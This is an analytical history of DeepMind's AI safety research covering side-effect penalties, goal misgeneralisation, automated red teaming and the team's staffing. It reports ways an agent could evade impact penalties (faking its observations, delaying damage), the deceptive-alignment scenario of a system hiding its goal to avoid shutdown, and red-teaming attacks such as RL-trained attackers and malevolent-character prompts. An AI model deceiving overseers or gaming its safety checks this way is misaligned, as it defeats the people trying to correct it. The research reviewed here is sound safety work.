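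In an environment without chance, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna told AXRP that the paper mainly offered a better foundation for existing methods rather than a new one. The paper also precisely defined interference as occurring when an agent with no task could do better on the additional reward by departing from the default policy. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method avoids interference, but only in environments without chance.

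In tests, the method avoided both interference and side effects when the software could compute it exactly. The exact version ran out of memory on a puzzle with three coins and three boxes. On that puzzle, a version that estimated the values with a small neural network still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without a penalty.

The 2020 paper also reversed DeepMind's advice on baselines. In its main example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the broken vase becomes the default as soon as the door is open, so the agent has no incentive to close it. Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but one that people want. The older inaction baseline compares the outcome with what would have happened if the door had never been opened, so the agent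 does have an incentive to close it.

Under the older baseline, an agent that had rescued the vase would put it back on the belt. Krakovna now blamed the reward function for that. She said it should reward the agent for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of once for the rescue. This works for a vase, but the designer again has to think of everything that matters. Krakovna conceded to Filan that specifying all the good consequences of, say, a cure for cancer would be difficult, and that every baseline so far was unsatisfying.

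### Who influenced whom

In 2016, *Concrete Problems* suggested comparing an agent's effects with those of a passive policy. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, compared an AI's effects with what would happen if nobody ever switched it on. Krakovna credits them with introducing the inaction baseline. Their treatment of impact was more philosophical, while she wanted to see how a measure behaved in specific examples. Since 2012, academic researchers had also been training agents to preserve a route back to their starting state.

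Interest was also growing outside DeepMind. On 30 May 2018, Garriga Alonso led a session at Cambridge (*Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, 2018) on Armstrong and Levinstein's paper and a new method by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh, in which an agent asks a supervisor which features of the environment it may change. On 6 June, Krakovna announced relative reachability (*AI Safety*, 2018).

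Turner was then working on whitelisting, in which an agent may cause only the kinds of change on an approved list. His post on that method, *Worrying about the Vase*, quotes Krakovna's explanation of offsetting, so he knew her work before he proposed AUP that September in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. There he said he was impressed by how many of the test environments relative reachability could handle, but he criticised it for depending on a good description of the world's states and for failing to discourage agents from gaining power. The first paper on AUP followed in December.

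The influence soon became mutual. *Conservative Agency* adopts Krakovna's division of impact measures into a baseline and a deviation measure. In 2019 she and her colleagues revised their paper to use a variant of Turner's stepwise baseline and to test his deviation measure alongside their own. A DeepMind blog post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, then presented the two approaches together.

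AUP and relative reachability appeared almost simultaneously, but not independently. Turner worked with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and was already looking for an impact measure, which makes him a strong substitute. But he argues for AUP partly by explaining why reachability is almost right, so he might have needed longer to find it without Krakovna's paper. A commenter on his post considered AUP more progress than they had thought possible, but added that relative reachability deserved some of the credit.

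### Can the penalties scale, and can an agent evade them?

Computing exact relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of states. A room with 20 objects that can each be in two positions has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues proposed using a representative sample of states, and AUP's use of a single auxiliary goal in SafeLife shows that much less computation can be enough. But SafeLife is still a grid, and Krakovna said in 2021 that nobody had done the basic tests in more realistic settings, such as a simulated robot walking around a room with vases in it.

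More computing power wouldn't settle what "doing nothing" means. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent could therefore spill coffee in the car without penalty, since the crash would have ruined the car anyway. "Follow the road" would be a better default, but somebody has to choose it for that task.

Turner initially hoped for a measure that needed no information about human values. In Armstrong's counterexample, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody cares if the water is ordinary, but the loss may be serious if it is some special kind. Krakovna agrees that a useful measure probably can't be entirely value-neutral. She suggests defining it over features that people care about, which an agent might learn while doing tasks for them. She isn't sure that this is easier than learning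 human values in general, but thinks a separate penalty would at least make the resulting reward easier to interpret.

A capable agent might also keep the measured impact low while having a large real effect. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several ways to do this. The agent could build a device that feeds it false observations, so that its auxiliary goals appear as achievable as before. It could start a chain of events early on that cancels a later penalty, or delay the damage until after the penalty period. Turner proposed allowing only actions that make the main goal more achievable than doing nothing, since all these tricks seem to involve a detour from that goal. This is plausible, but he presented it as a conjecture. Krakovna worries that a measure that seems to work could give developers a false sense of security and lead them to omit better safeguards.

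Even with a perfect impact measure, someone has to decide how heavily to penalize impact. Both researchers suggest starting with a penalty so large that the agent does nothing, then reducing it until the agent becomes useful. By 2021 Turner had lost much of his enthusiasm for impact measures as a way to control very powerful systems, partly because of this step. He told AXRP that competing companies would be tempted to allow a little more impact each time, and that one would eventually go too far. He also thought the approach didn't deal with systems whose learned goals differ from the ones their designers gave them.

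Krakovna still considered the work useful, mainly because it clarified what people want from an agent. A system that learns its reward from human feedback also has to decide when to clean up after itself and when to avoid interfering with other people. Researchers can therefore use test cases for impact measures to check whether such a system has learned the right behavior, even if its reward never includes an impact penalty.

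### Later use and DeepMind's share

Early uptake was mostly among researchers already interested in side effects. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) credits both Turner's and Krakovna's groups with progress on defining side effects, and extends the subject to SafeLife. Turner didn't know in 2019 why preserving random goals, as AUP does, should protect anything people care about, and he wrote *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* to find out.

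Language-model agents now act on real computer systems, so a general penalty for side effects would be more useful than in 2018. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to such agents, making them more cautious when a group of weaker overseers is concerned about an action. The paper owes more to Turner's work than to DeepMind's, although it also cites the lab's relative reachability measure.

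In slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna asked whether anyone needed to measure side effects, or whether agents could learn from people to avoid them. Her group answered in 2020 that nobody knew how well such learning would carry over to new situations, and that a general penalty for side effects could reduce the feedback an agent needs. Language models have made learning from people more attractive, because they start with some knowledge of what people would mind losing.

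None of DeepMind's work on impact measures required its computing resources. The agents in the 2018 paper stored their values in tables, and the neural network in the 2020 paper had hidden layers of 30 units. Krakovna had named low impact as a key challenge before she joined the company, so she might well have worked on it elsewhere. Without DeepMind, Turner or somebody else would probably have published a measure of this kind within about a year. The sushi and vase tests, and the separation of baseline from deviation, might have taken longer. Turner's group used these parts of the work most directly.

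## Goal misgeneralisation and automated red teaming, 2021–2022

An impact penalty is part of the reward, so it can't help if an agent learns to pursue something other than its reward, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. DeepMind published a paper on this failure in October 2022, 17 months after a group of mostly academic researchers had demonstrated it. In February 2022 DeepMind had also published a method for using one language model to find harmful behaviour in another, and Anthropic followed in September with a large study that used human testers. Others were already ahead on goal misgeneralisation and close behind on red teaming, but this time DeepMind had large language models that few of them could match.

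### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation can occur when the reward is correct but fits more than one goal during training. In a new situation where those goals require different behaviour, the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, and scores badly. In specification gaming, by contrast, the agent scores well by exploiting an incorrect reward.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. Going to the door and going to something red then earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent may navigate skilfully to a red chair. If it bumped into walls instead, that would be an ordinary capability failure.

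The door example comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which MIRI supported. They were mainly concerned with trained systems that search through possible plans for the one that best meets an objective of their own. They called matching the training objective to the designers' intentions "outer alignment", and matching the system's own objective to the training objective "inner alignment". Their analogy was evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes choose not to have children.

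DeepMind had some influence on this paper. Hubinger and colleagues describe their problem as a kind of "reward-result gap", a term from DeepMind's 2018 agenda on reward modelling, and they thank Jan Leike for feedback. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had publicly discussed related concerns in 2016, so the basic idea didn't depend on DeepMind.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin.

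The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Fetching the coin and running right both earn 10 points for every completed training level, so the reward doesn't favour fetching the coin. If the designer places the coin at random in 2% of the levels, and an agent running right hits half of those coins by accident, running right earns an average of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9 points, against 10 for fetching the coin. The difference is small, but when Langosco and colleagues randomised the coin's position in 2% of levels, their agents pursued it far more reliably. In practice, the difficulty is knowing in advance which feature to vary.

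It isn't always obvious which goal an agent should have learned. In another experiment, the reward in each training maze was a yellow line, so seeking yellow objects and seeking lines would have been rewarded equally. In test mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

An agent can also learn two wrong goals at once. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward was still to come. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The component choosing actions had apparently learned to move right, while the other had learned to assign high value to the wall.

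The paper also offers a formal test for whether a failing agent is pursuing a goal. The test calculates how likely it is that the agent's path came from pursuing some reward rather than from following fixed reactions to what it saw. In a small grid, this probability was over 99.9% for a path to the goal's old location and about 7% for aimless wandering. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

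### What DeepMind added in 2022

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Its definition requires that the system's behaviour in a new situation fits some unintended goal, and that the system could still do the intended task with a little retraining or a better prompt. The second condition excludes systems that fail because they lack the skill. The system doesn't have to contain a goal in any deeper sense.

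One of their examples is an agent that earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. The grid holds up to ten trees. When $n$ are left, and $n$ is less than ten, the probability that a new one appears at each step is

$$\max\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

The chance of a new tree growing at each step is about 0.29 when nine trees are standing, so an agent can harvest roughly 29 trees every 100 steps indefinitely. The chance falls to about 0.09 with one tree and to one in a million with none.

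An untrained agent chops so badly that trees are always plentiful, and any improvement earns more reward. Its experience therefore fits both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". In the experiment, the agent got better at chopping and cleared every tree in most of its 256 copies of the grid. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees remained.

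It is debatable whether this agent had learned a wrong goal or had just not finished learning. The example adds a case in which the agent caused the change in its situation by becoming more skilful, so a designer who tested it early on would have seen no problem.

Another example uses Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten sample conversations in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, with no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The instructions called for an answer once all the values were known, but every sample included questions, so the samples also fitted the goal of asking something first. The mistake is harmless, but it shows that goal misgeneralisation can arise from a prompt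 alone.

The most convincing example of goal misgeneralisation arose unintentionally, in an agent that DeepMind had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside an expert it could follow. When researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could observe its negative rewards.

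A possible fifth case is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting despite being trained to be harmless. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this may not count, because the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first. They also acknowledge that they built many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens.

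They worried most about a more capable system that pursues the wrong goal but knows its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves. During training it would act exactly like a system with the right goal, so both would get the same reward even if the reward function were perfect. Hubinger and colleagues had made much the same argument in 2019 under the name "deceptive alignment".

### DeepMind's share of goal misgeneralisation

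Langosco and co-authors had already published the closest substitute for DeepMind's work on goal misgeneralisation. Langosco was at Cambridge, and the main co-authors included researchers at Tübingen and Edinburgh. The original team met through AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps newcomers start research projects. Koch and Langosco had each independently proposed demonstrating the failure, which suggests that others would have soon thought of it too. A training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, which a university could easily provide.

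DeepMind researchers did contribute to the earlier project. Rohin Shah gave guidance and later proposed the name "goal misgeneralisation" to replace "objective robustness failure". Laurent Orseau ran the experiment on detecting goals, using a method he had developed with DeepMind colleagues in 2018. But he joined after the conference deadline for adding authors, so he had no part in the main demonstrations.

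Without DeepMind, the CoinRun result would have appeared at about the same time. The extension to language models might have taken another year or so. The Gopher example required only a prompt and a capable model, and OpenAI already sold access to its models. The agent that followed the wrong bot would have been harder to replace, because it came from a separate DeepMind project.

Later researchers have mostly used the concept in arguments. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites both papers and uses the distinction between skills and goals to argue that if a system plans with a biased idea of what is good, improving its predictions about the world will make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. A fix for ordinary failures of generalisation could therefore make goal misgeneralisation worse.

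*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats goal misgeneralisation as one of two general ways in which training on reward could produce a misaligned agent. It cites DeepMind's paper but explains the idea with the coin example. In 2026 *The Veto Variable* credited Langosco and colleagues with the demonstration and called DeepMind's examples companions to it. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) retrained the standard agent and proposed an algorithm that keeps learning in the new levels without reward. This suggests that DeepMind's paper helped to spread the idea, but that people were persuaded mainly by the earlier experiment.

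### Using one language model to attack another

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. *STAR* (2024) distinguishes it from ordinary use by the tester's intent to produce bad behaviour. Before 2022, people usually wrote attacks on language models by hand, which was slow and limited how many they could try.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the process in three stages:

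1. An attacking model writes test questions.
2. The target model answers them.
3. A classifier, a third model trained to recognise offensive text, flags the bad answers.

The target was a chatbot version of Gopher, and the main attacking model was also Gopher. The simplest attack gave the attacking model the start of a numbered list of "questions to ask someone" and let it continue, which produced half a million different questions. The classifier flagged 18,444 (3.7%) of the chatbot's replies as offensive.

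Perez and colleagues then made the attacks harder to withstand by showing the attacking model examples of questions that had worked, training it to imitate them, or using RL. The RL reward was $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. A reply with $r = 0.5$ gives a reward of 0.69, and one with $r = 0.99$ gives 4.6. They also penalised the attacking model for drifting too far from how it wrote before RL, which kept its questions varied.

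The table compares questions from these methods with questions from an earlier collection by paid human testers. The last column gives a rough measure of variety, the share of the questions' three-word sequences that are unique.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Unique sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher, simple prompt | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Gopher, prompt with examples | 7.7% | 66.8% |
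| Gopher, trained on examples | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Gopher, RL with a stronger penalty | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Gopher, RL with a weaker penalty | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Human testers | 11.7% | 69.1% |

The attacking model had its highest success rate with the weaker penalty, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible tended to work. Developers can learn little about the rest of the chatbot's behaviour from success on one theme. With the stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those from the human testers.

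Other tests looked for specific harms. Of the half-million replies to the simple questions, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words from Gopher's training data. The attacking model generated 100,000 requests for phone numbers, and 3,206 of the chatbot's replies included one. Some of the numbers belonged to real helplines, which the chatbot sometimes suggested in the wrong context, and in one reply it gave a hospital's number as its own. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made further ones more likely, so such conversations are worth ending early.

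All the figures for offensive replies depend on the classifier, which agreed with human labels 84.5% of the time on the data set used to test it. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, nearly 10,000 of the 18,444 flagged replies would be harmless. Perez and colleagues recommend checking flagged replies with people or other classifiers, and present the method as a complement to human testing.

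An attacking model trained with RL may also learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a follow-up that rewards variety, includes an example question about whether a cat is a good friend. The target politely replied that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier gave this reply a 98.7% probability of being toxic. None of the paper's human participants got a reply that scored above 50%, which the paper presents as evidence for automation. But the cat example suggests that some of the attacking model's extra successes were false positives.

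### Anthropic's human testers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) used a more expensive method in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 people to provoke Anthropic's models in open-ended conversations, and Anthropic released the resulting 38,961 attacks for other researchers to use. Most testers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. At those rates, the whole collection would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000.

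The study compared models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and several safety methods. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the others showed no clear trend. The most resistant models at any size generated 16 answers and kept the least harmful, though they often resisted attacks by being evasive. DeepMind's paper had tested one chatbot in much more depth but had no comparable results on how safety training works at different model sizes.

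Human testing had its own weaknesses. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, and reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. The released data also lacked a kind of attack that Anthropic's staff had found, which was to ask the model to play a malevolent character.

The two projects were not independent. Ganguli and colleagues discussed DeepMind's method and planned to compare it with their own, and Ethan Perez, who led the DeepMind research, also co-wrote the Anthropic paper. DeepMind's automated method still relied on human work, because DeepMind had trained its classifier on conversations that human testers had written and labelled.

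### Did access to large models matter?

Most of DeepMind's earlier safety research could have run on a university's computers, but training Gopher to generate attacks needed more computing power. Perez and colleagues spread the model across 128 of Google's specialised TPU processors. They also needed Gopher's training data to find out what it had memorised. In 821 of the 1,709 leaks, the copied passage occurred only once in that data, which an outsider could seldom have confirmed.

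The basic method also worked with a much smaller attacking model. In an appendix, Perez and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, one-fortieth the size of the original attacker. Its simple questions drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time, slightly more often than the large model's. When its prompt favoured the most successful earlier questions, the figure rose to 13.4%. These questions were still more varied than the human testers', though about as many were themselves offensive.

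Access mattered more for the model being tested. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the chatbots in the earlier human-written collection had at most 2.7 billion parameters. A university could have tested models of that size, but it would have learned less about the large models that companies were preparing to release. Anthropic had its own 52-billion-parameter model and its training data, and OpenAI had GPT-3, so DeepMind's resources reduced the number of possible substitutes but did not make it the only candidate. If DeepMind had not existed, there would have been no Gopher to test, so its credit has to come from the method and the general lessons.

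Perez was the person most likely to have done this work elsewhere. He was also affiliated with New York University, had fellowships from the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, and was working with Anthropic within months. Others had already used language models to help human testers write questions, and full automation was a fairly short step. His DeepMind colleagues built the RL system, and Geoffrey Irving supervised the project. Without DeepMind, a similar paper would probably have appeared within a year, perhaps with a smaller model and without the study of memorised data.

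A year's delay would have mattered more for automated red teaming than for the gridworlds, because companies were about to release chatbots to the public and other researchers soon developed the method further. Like the curiosity paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continued the work on training attackers with RL. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (November 2026) cites both the DeepMind and Anthropic papers, along with HarmBench, a standard benchmark for automated red teaming. It is about how to judge whether a reply is really harmful, the weakest stage of DeepMind's 2022 method.

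## Who else could have done the work, and what the team built inside DeepMind

DeepMind's credit for its safety papers depends partly on where the researchers who wrote them would otherwise have worked, and whether another employer had the money and positions to hire them.

### Four careers

Jan Leike came to DeepMind from the Australian National University and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and later left for OpenAI and then Anthropic. Without DeepMind, he would probably have stayed in Oxford a little longer and then gone to OpenAI. He wanted to run experiments on deep RL agents, and OpenAI was a better place for that than FHI, which was led by a philosopher. The 2017 paper on human preferences would have been little different, since OpenAI led it. His 2018 agenda on reward modelling might have been written at OpenAI, where the two proposals it most resembles, amplification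 and debate, were developed.

Tom Everitt had moved from ANU to DeepMind by the end of 2018. In the baseline world he would most likely have taken a university post, perhaps at Oxford, where Ryan Carey was working on causal influence diagrams. In 2021 Lewis Hammond led a paper from Oxford with DeepMind co-authors that extended the diagrams to games with several players.

Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind, and has since moved to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI lost whatever DeepMind gained from him, although Paul Christiano kept Irving's team there going. Without DeepMind, Irving might have stayed at OpenAI.

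Rohin Shah did his doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where he also wrote a weekly newsletter on new alignment research. One of his papers there, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), offers another way to avoid side effects. People usually arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room is evidence that they have avoided breaking it. An agent that simulates how the room came to look as it does can infer that it should avoid breaking the vase too. Shah had therefore worked on one of DeepMind's main safety problems before he joined. If he had not joined, he would probably have continued his research at Berkeley or another laboratory.

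By 2024 DeepMind had hired several more people who could have done its safety research elsewhere, which is partly why it now looks hard to replace. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* at Berkeley, led its AI safety and alignment organisation. Allan Dafoe had left an AI governance research centre in Oxford to join. Alexander Turner, whose impact measure appeared three months after Krakovna's, was working there on steering language models by changing their internal activity.

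A simple formula shows why it matters where a laboratory finds its staff. Suppose it employs $N$ safety researchers. Without it, each has a probability $p$ of doing safety research elsewhere, at a fraction $q$ of their present productivity. The field then loses the equivalent of

$$N(1 - pq)$$

researchers. With 20 people, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, the loss is 20 × 0.28 = 5.6. If the same 20 people were engineers who had never thought about safety before, $p$ might be 0.2, and the loss would be 20 × 0.84 = 16.8. These values are guesses, but the best-known names on DeepMind's papers clearly belong to the former group. DeepMind may have made more difference by drawing engineers into the field, though their careers are much harder to trace.

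The formula also assumes that other employers would have created extra posts for these people.

### Could other employers have afforded them?

The nonprofits and university centres were small, but most were growing. Besides CHAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the table includes Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that studied how to break hard questions into parts that people can check.

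| Organisation | Spent in 2018 | Spent in 2019 | Planned for 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | $3.75 million | $6 million | $6.8 million |
| CHAI | $1.45 million | $2 million | $2.15 million |
| Ought | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2.5 million |

FHI did not share its accounts, but in 2018 it received a three-year grant of $13.4 million (about $4.5 million a year), largely for AI safety.

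MIRI had the largest budget in the table but was probably the worst substitute. It did mathematics that had little to do with neural networks. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private, so the rest of the field could seldom build on its later work.

CHAI was a much better match. In 2018 its researchers worked on agents that ask a designer questions about an unclear reward function, and on learning from people who misunderstand how their surroundings work. It also had money to grow. It spent $2 million in 2019, about $1 million less than it had expected, and still had $4.65 million in cash and pledges, enough for more than two years. At $150,000 a year per researcher, the unspent $1 million would have paid for six.

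FHI seemed to be short of suitable people more than money, so it might have been glad to hire some of DeepMind's researchers, whose work was similar enough to its own. In 2019 Carey tested quantilisation, a way of limiting optimisation that Everitt and colleagues had used against corrupted rewards. The same year, Zachary Kenton and others at Oxford studied whether agents trained in a few environments would avoid catastrophes in new ones. Kenton later joined DeepMind and co-wrote its paper on goal misgeneralisation.

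But Oxford was a difficult place to build a large team. The university apparently required another of its institutes to have the money for a researcher's entire four- or five-year contract before hiring them, or $600,000 to $750,000 per person at $150,000 a year. By late 2021 the university had apparently stopped FHI from raising funds, and the institute closed in 2024. Researchers who had chosen FHI over DeepMind in 2017 would have had a few good years there before needing another job.

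Only OpenAI could match DeepMind's salaries and computing power, especially after Microsoft agreed in 2019 to invest $1 billion in it. If OpenAI had existed in the baseline world, it could probably have taken on the experimental half of DeepMind's team. The theorists would have fitted better at universities.

### Counting the papers

Riedel and Deibel tried to measure each organisation's output in their *TAI safety bibliographic database*. TAI is transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their main analysis covers about 360 papers, books and reports that 17 organisations produced from 2016 to 2020. The largest contributors of technical research were CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI, so at least three other organisations ranked roughly alongside DeepMind.

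Institutions outside the 17 organisations also produced a good deal of the work. They account for 19 of the database's 92 technical papers from 2019 (21%) and 32 of its 82 from 2020 (39%). Their true shares are probably higher, because Riedel and Deibel asked the 17 organisations for lists of their work and had no such lists from anyone else.

Their method can also give DeepMind too much credit. They divide the credit for a joint paper equally among the organisations behind it, but ANU isn't one of the 17. The paper on corrupted rewards, whose lead author was at ANU, would therefore seem to count as DeepMind's alone. They advise against reading much into citation counts, comparing this to judging a subject's importance by how much people discuss it on Twitter.

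Riedel and Deibel leave out of their database any paper that somebody would probably have written even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. This test excludes a lot of ordinary machine learning, but a paper can pass it and still be easy to replace, since researchers at Berkeley and Oxford had the same worries as those at DeepMind.

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, questioned the test in the comments. The database included AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, whose lead author was Dan Hendrycks and which had DeepMind co-authors. It left out another paper Hendrycks led that year, which had four times as many citations but no DeepMind co-author. Riedel replied that Hendrycks's papers were borderline and would probably have appeared anyway. Steinhardt agreed that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but thought that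 most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would fail such a strict test too.

Steinhardt made this remark in passing while arguing about something else, and he said he was biased in favour of the students he was defending. Still, he knew the research well, and he was imagining a world in which nobody worked on safety for the sake of transformative AI. Removing only DeepMind should cause a shorter delay, at least for the typical paper.

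### Robustness and verification

The argument was mostly about robustness, the part of DeepMind's safety research with the most competition. An adversarial example is an input altered, often invisibly, to make a neural network err. For example, small changes to the pixels in a photo can switch the network's label from "panda" to "gibbon". Researchers can search for such inputs, train the network on them, or use verification, which tries to prove that no alteration up to a certain size will cause a mistake.

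For a very simple classifier, the proof takes one line. Suppose it answers "stop sign" whenever the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is above zero, and an attacker can change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker can lower the score by at most

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2|)$$

With weights of 2 and −1 and inputs of 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.7. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the attacker can lower it by 0.3, which isn't enough to change the answer. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, the attacker can lower it by 0.75, and the classifier misses the stop sign.

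The set of outputs an attacker can reach in a deep network has a complicated shape, so Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University enclosed it in a larger, simpler set. If every output in the larger set gives the right answer, no permitted attack can succeed. If some don't, the test is inconclusive, because those may be outputs that no attacker can reach. Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Percy Liang published a different method at about the same time.

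Steinhardt said that these two papers started this line of research and that many other researchers then tried to extend them. He thought that about half of the DeepMind papers in the database were on almost the same topics, and that some were direct follow-ups to Wong's. Riedel said he would remove most of those as well. Steinhardt co-wrote one of the two founding papers, so he had a stake in who came first. But the order of events isn't in dispute, so DeepMind deserves little counterfactual credit for verification. Without DeepMind, the field would probably have been a few months behind.

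The number of academics in the area supports this. The Emerging Technology Observatory's research almanac, which defines AI safety very broadly, counts 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author in the United States. It puts the American share at 21%, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Most have nothing to do with the problems in *Concrete Problems*, but robustness is one topic that attracts ordinary machine learning researchers.

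DeepMind's work on testing agents had fewer competitors. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2019), by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, deals with failures too rare to find by chance. If an agent crashes a simulated car once in 100,000 runs, testers who choose starting conditions at random will need 100,000 runs on average to see one crash. The agent's earlier versions crash far more often, so the researchers use them to learn which conditions are dangerous and then try those conditions on the finished agent. If this makes a crash 100 times more likely, 1,000 runs are enough. The method could miss failures that appear only when the agent becomes more capable, because the earlier versions would never have shown them.

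DeepMind's vocabulary may have spread more widely than its results. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a paper from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, drew on DeepMind's description of robustness to choose search terms for finding research on the subject, most of which was written outside DeepMind.

### Would Google Brain have built a safety team?

Google Brain had the staff for a safety team. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, three of whom worked there in 2016. Google Brain also had as much computing power as anyone, but it lacked a sustained interest in any safety problem except robustness.

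Its 2018 contributions were about adversarial examples. One paper summarised a competition between attackers and defenders of image classifiers. Tom Brown, who had worked on the 2017 human preferences paper, and Catherine Olsson announced a contest to build a classifier that could withstand any unambiguous image an attacker chose, however heavily altered. Justin Gilmer and others argued that the field paid too much attention to imperceptible changes, since real attackers are seldom limited to them. This work was useful for understanding how systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, but it didn't amount to a programme on misspecified rewards or agents that resist interruption. Dario Amodei, who might have led such a programme, was at OpenAI by 2017.

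Without DeepMind, Brain might have done more safety work than it did, because Google already had a safety team in London and little reason to pay for another in California. Olsson or one of the *Concrete Problems* group might otherwise have persuaded Google to start one. But DeepMind's team had the support of Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, and it isn't clear who at Brain would have given a team similar support. Brain seems a plausible substitute for DeepMind on the gridworlds and a strong one on robustness, but it was a weak one on the mathematics of incentives.

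### What the team built inside the company

Besides publishing papers, DeepMind built a team of people who understood both the research and the company. In 2024 the part of the team that worked on severe risks from future AI had 30 to 50 members, depending on who is counted. It had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% up to that point in 2024. That is about 1.9-fold growth in total (1.39 × 1.37), which implies roughly 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022. These numbers exclude staff who worked on the safety of current products or on adversarial robustness.

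In 2022 this team had little to do with some of DeepMind's main projects. That May the company published Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. Somebody on LessWrong asked why the safety team hadn't helped with the paper's section on safety. A member of the team replied that they would have been happy to talk if Gato's developers had asked. But the member thought writing safety sections for every paper that might be progress towards human-level AI would be a bad use of time, and didn't consider Gato especially dangerous. The team preferred to improve general knowledge of safety, and to work on a general policy for releasing models instead of arguing about each one.

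That is a reasonable division of labour for a group of about 20 people. It also means that for most of 2016 to 2022, the team probably had a modest influence on what DeepMind built. Its members had a lot of freedom partly because the rest of the company didn't depend on them.

This had changed by 2024. The team led the development of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which describes what the company should do when a model approaches certain dangerous capabilities. It also tested the Gemini models for such capabilities and reported the results, and released Gemma Scope, a large set of tools for examining the internal workings of two smaller models. Critics pointed out that the framework contained no commitments. The team agreed, but said that the science was too young for fixed rules and that what mattered was whether the company did the work.

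A university could not have replaced the team's internal work, because outsiders can publish a test but can't run it on a model that Google hasn't released. But there are no DeepMind models to test in the baseline world, so the internal work is valuable there only to the extent that Google would have built similar models at Brain. It very probably would have, and would then have reached the age of chatbots without an experienced safety team. Google could have copied the written safety framework from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose versions came earlier, but hiring and training people to carry it out would have taken longer, perhaps two or three years.

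### The responsibility team is a different group

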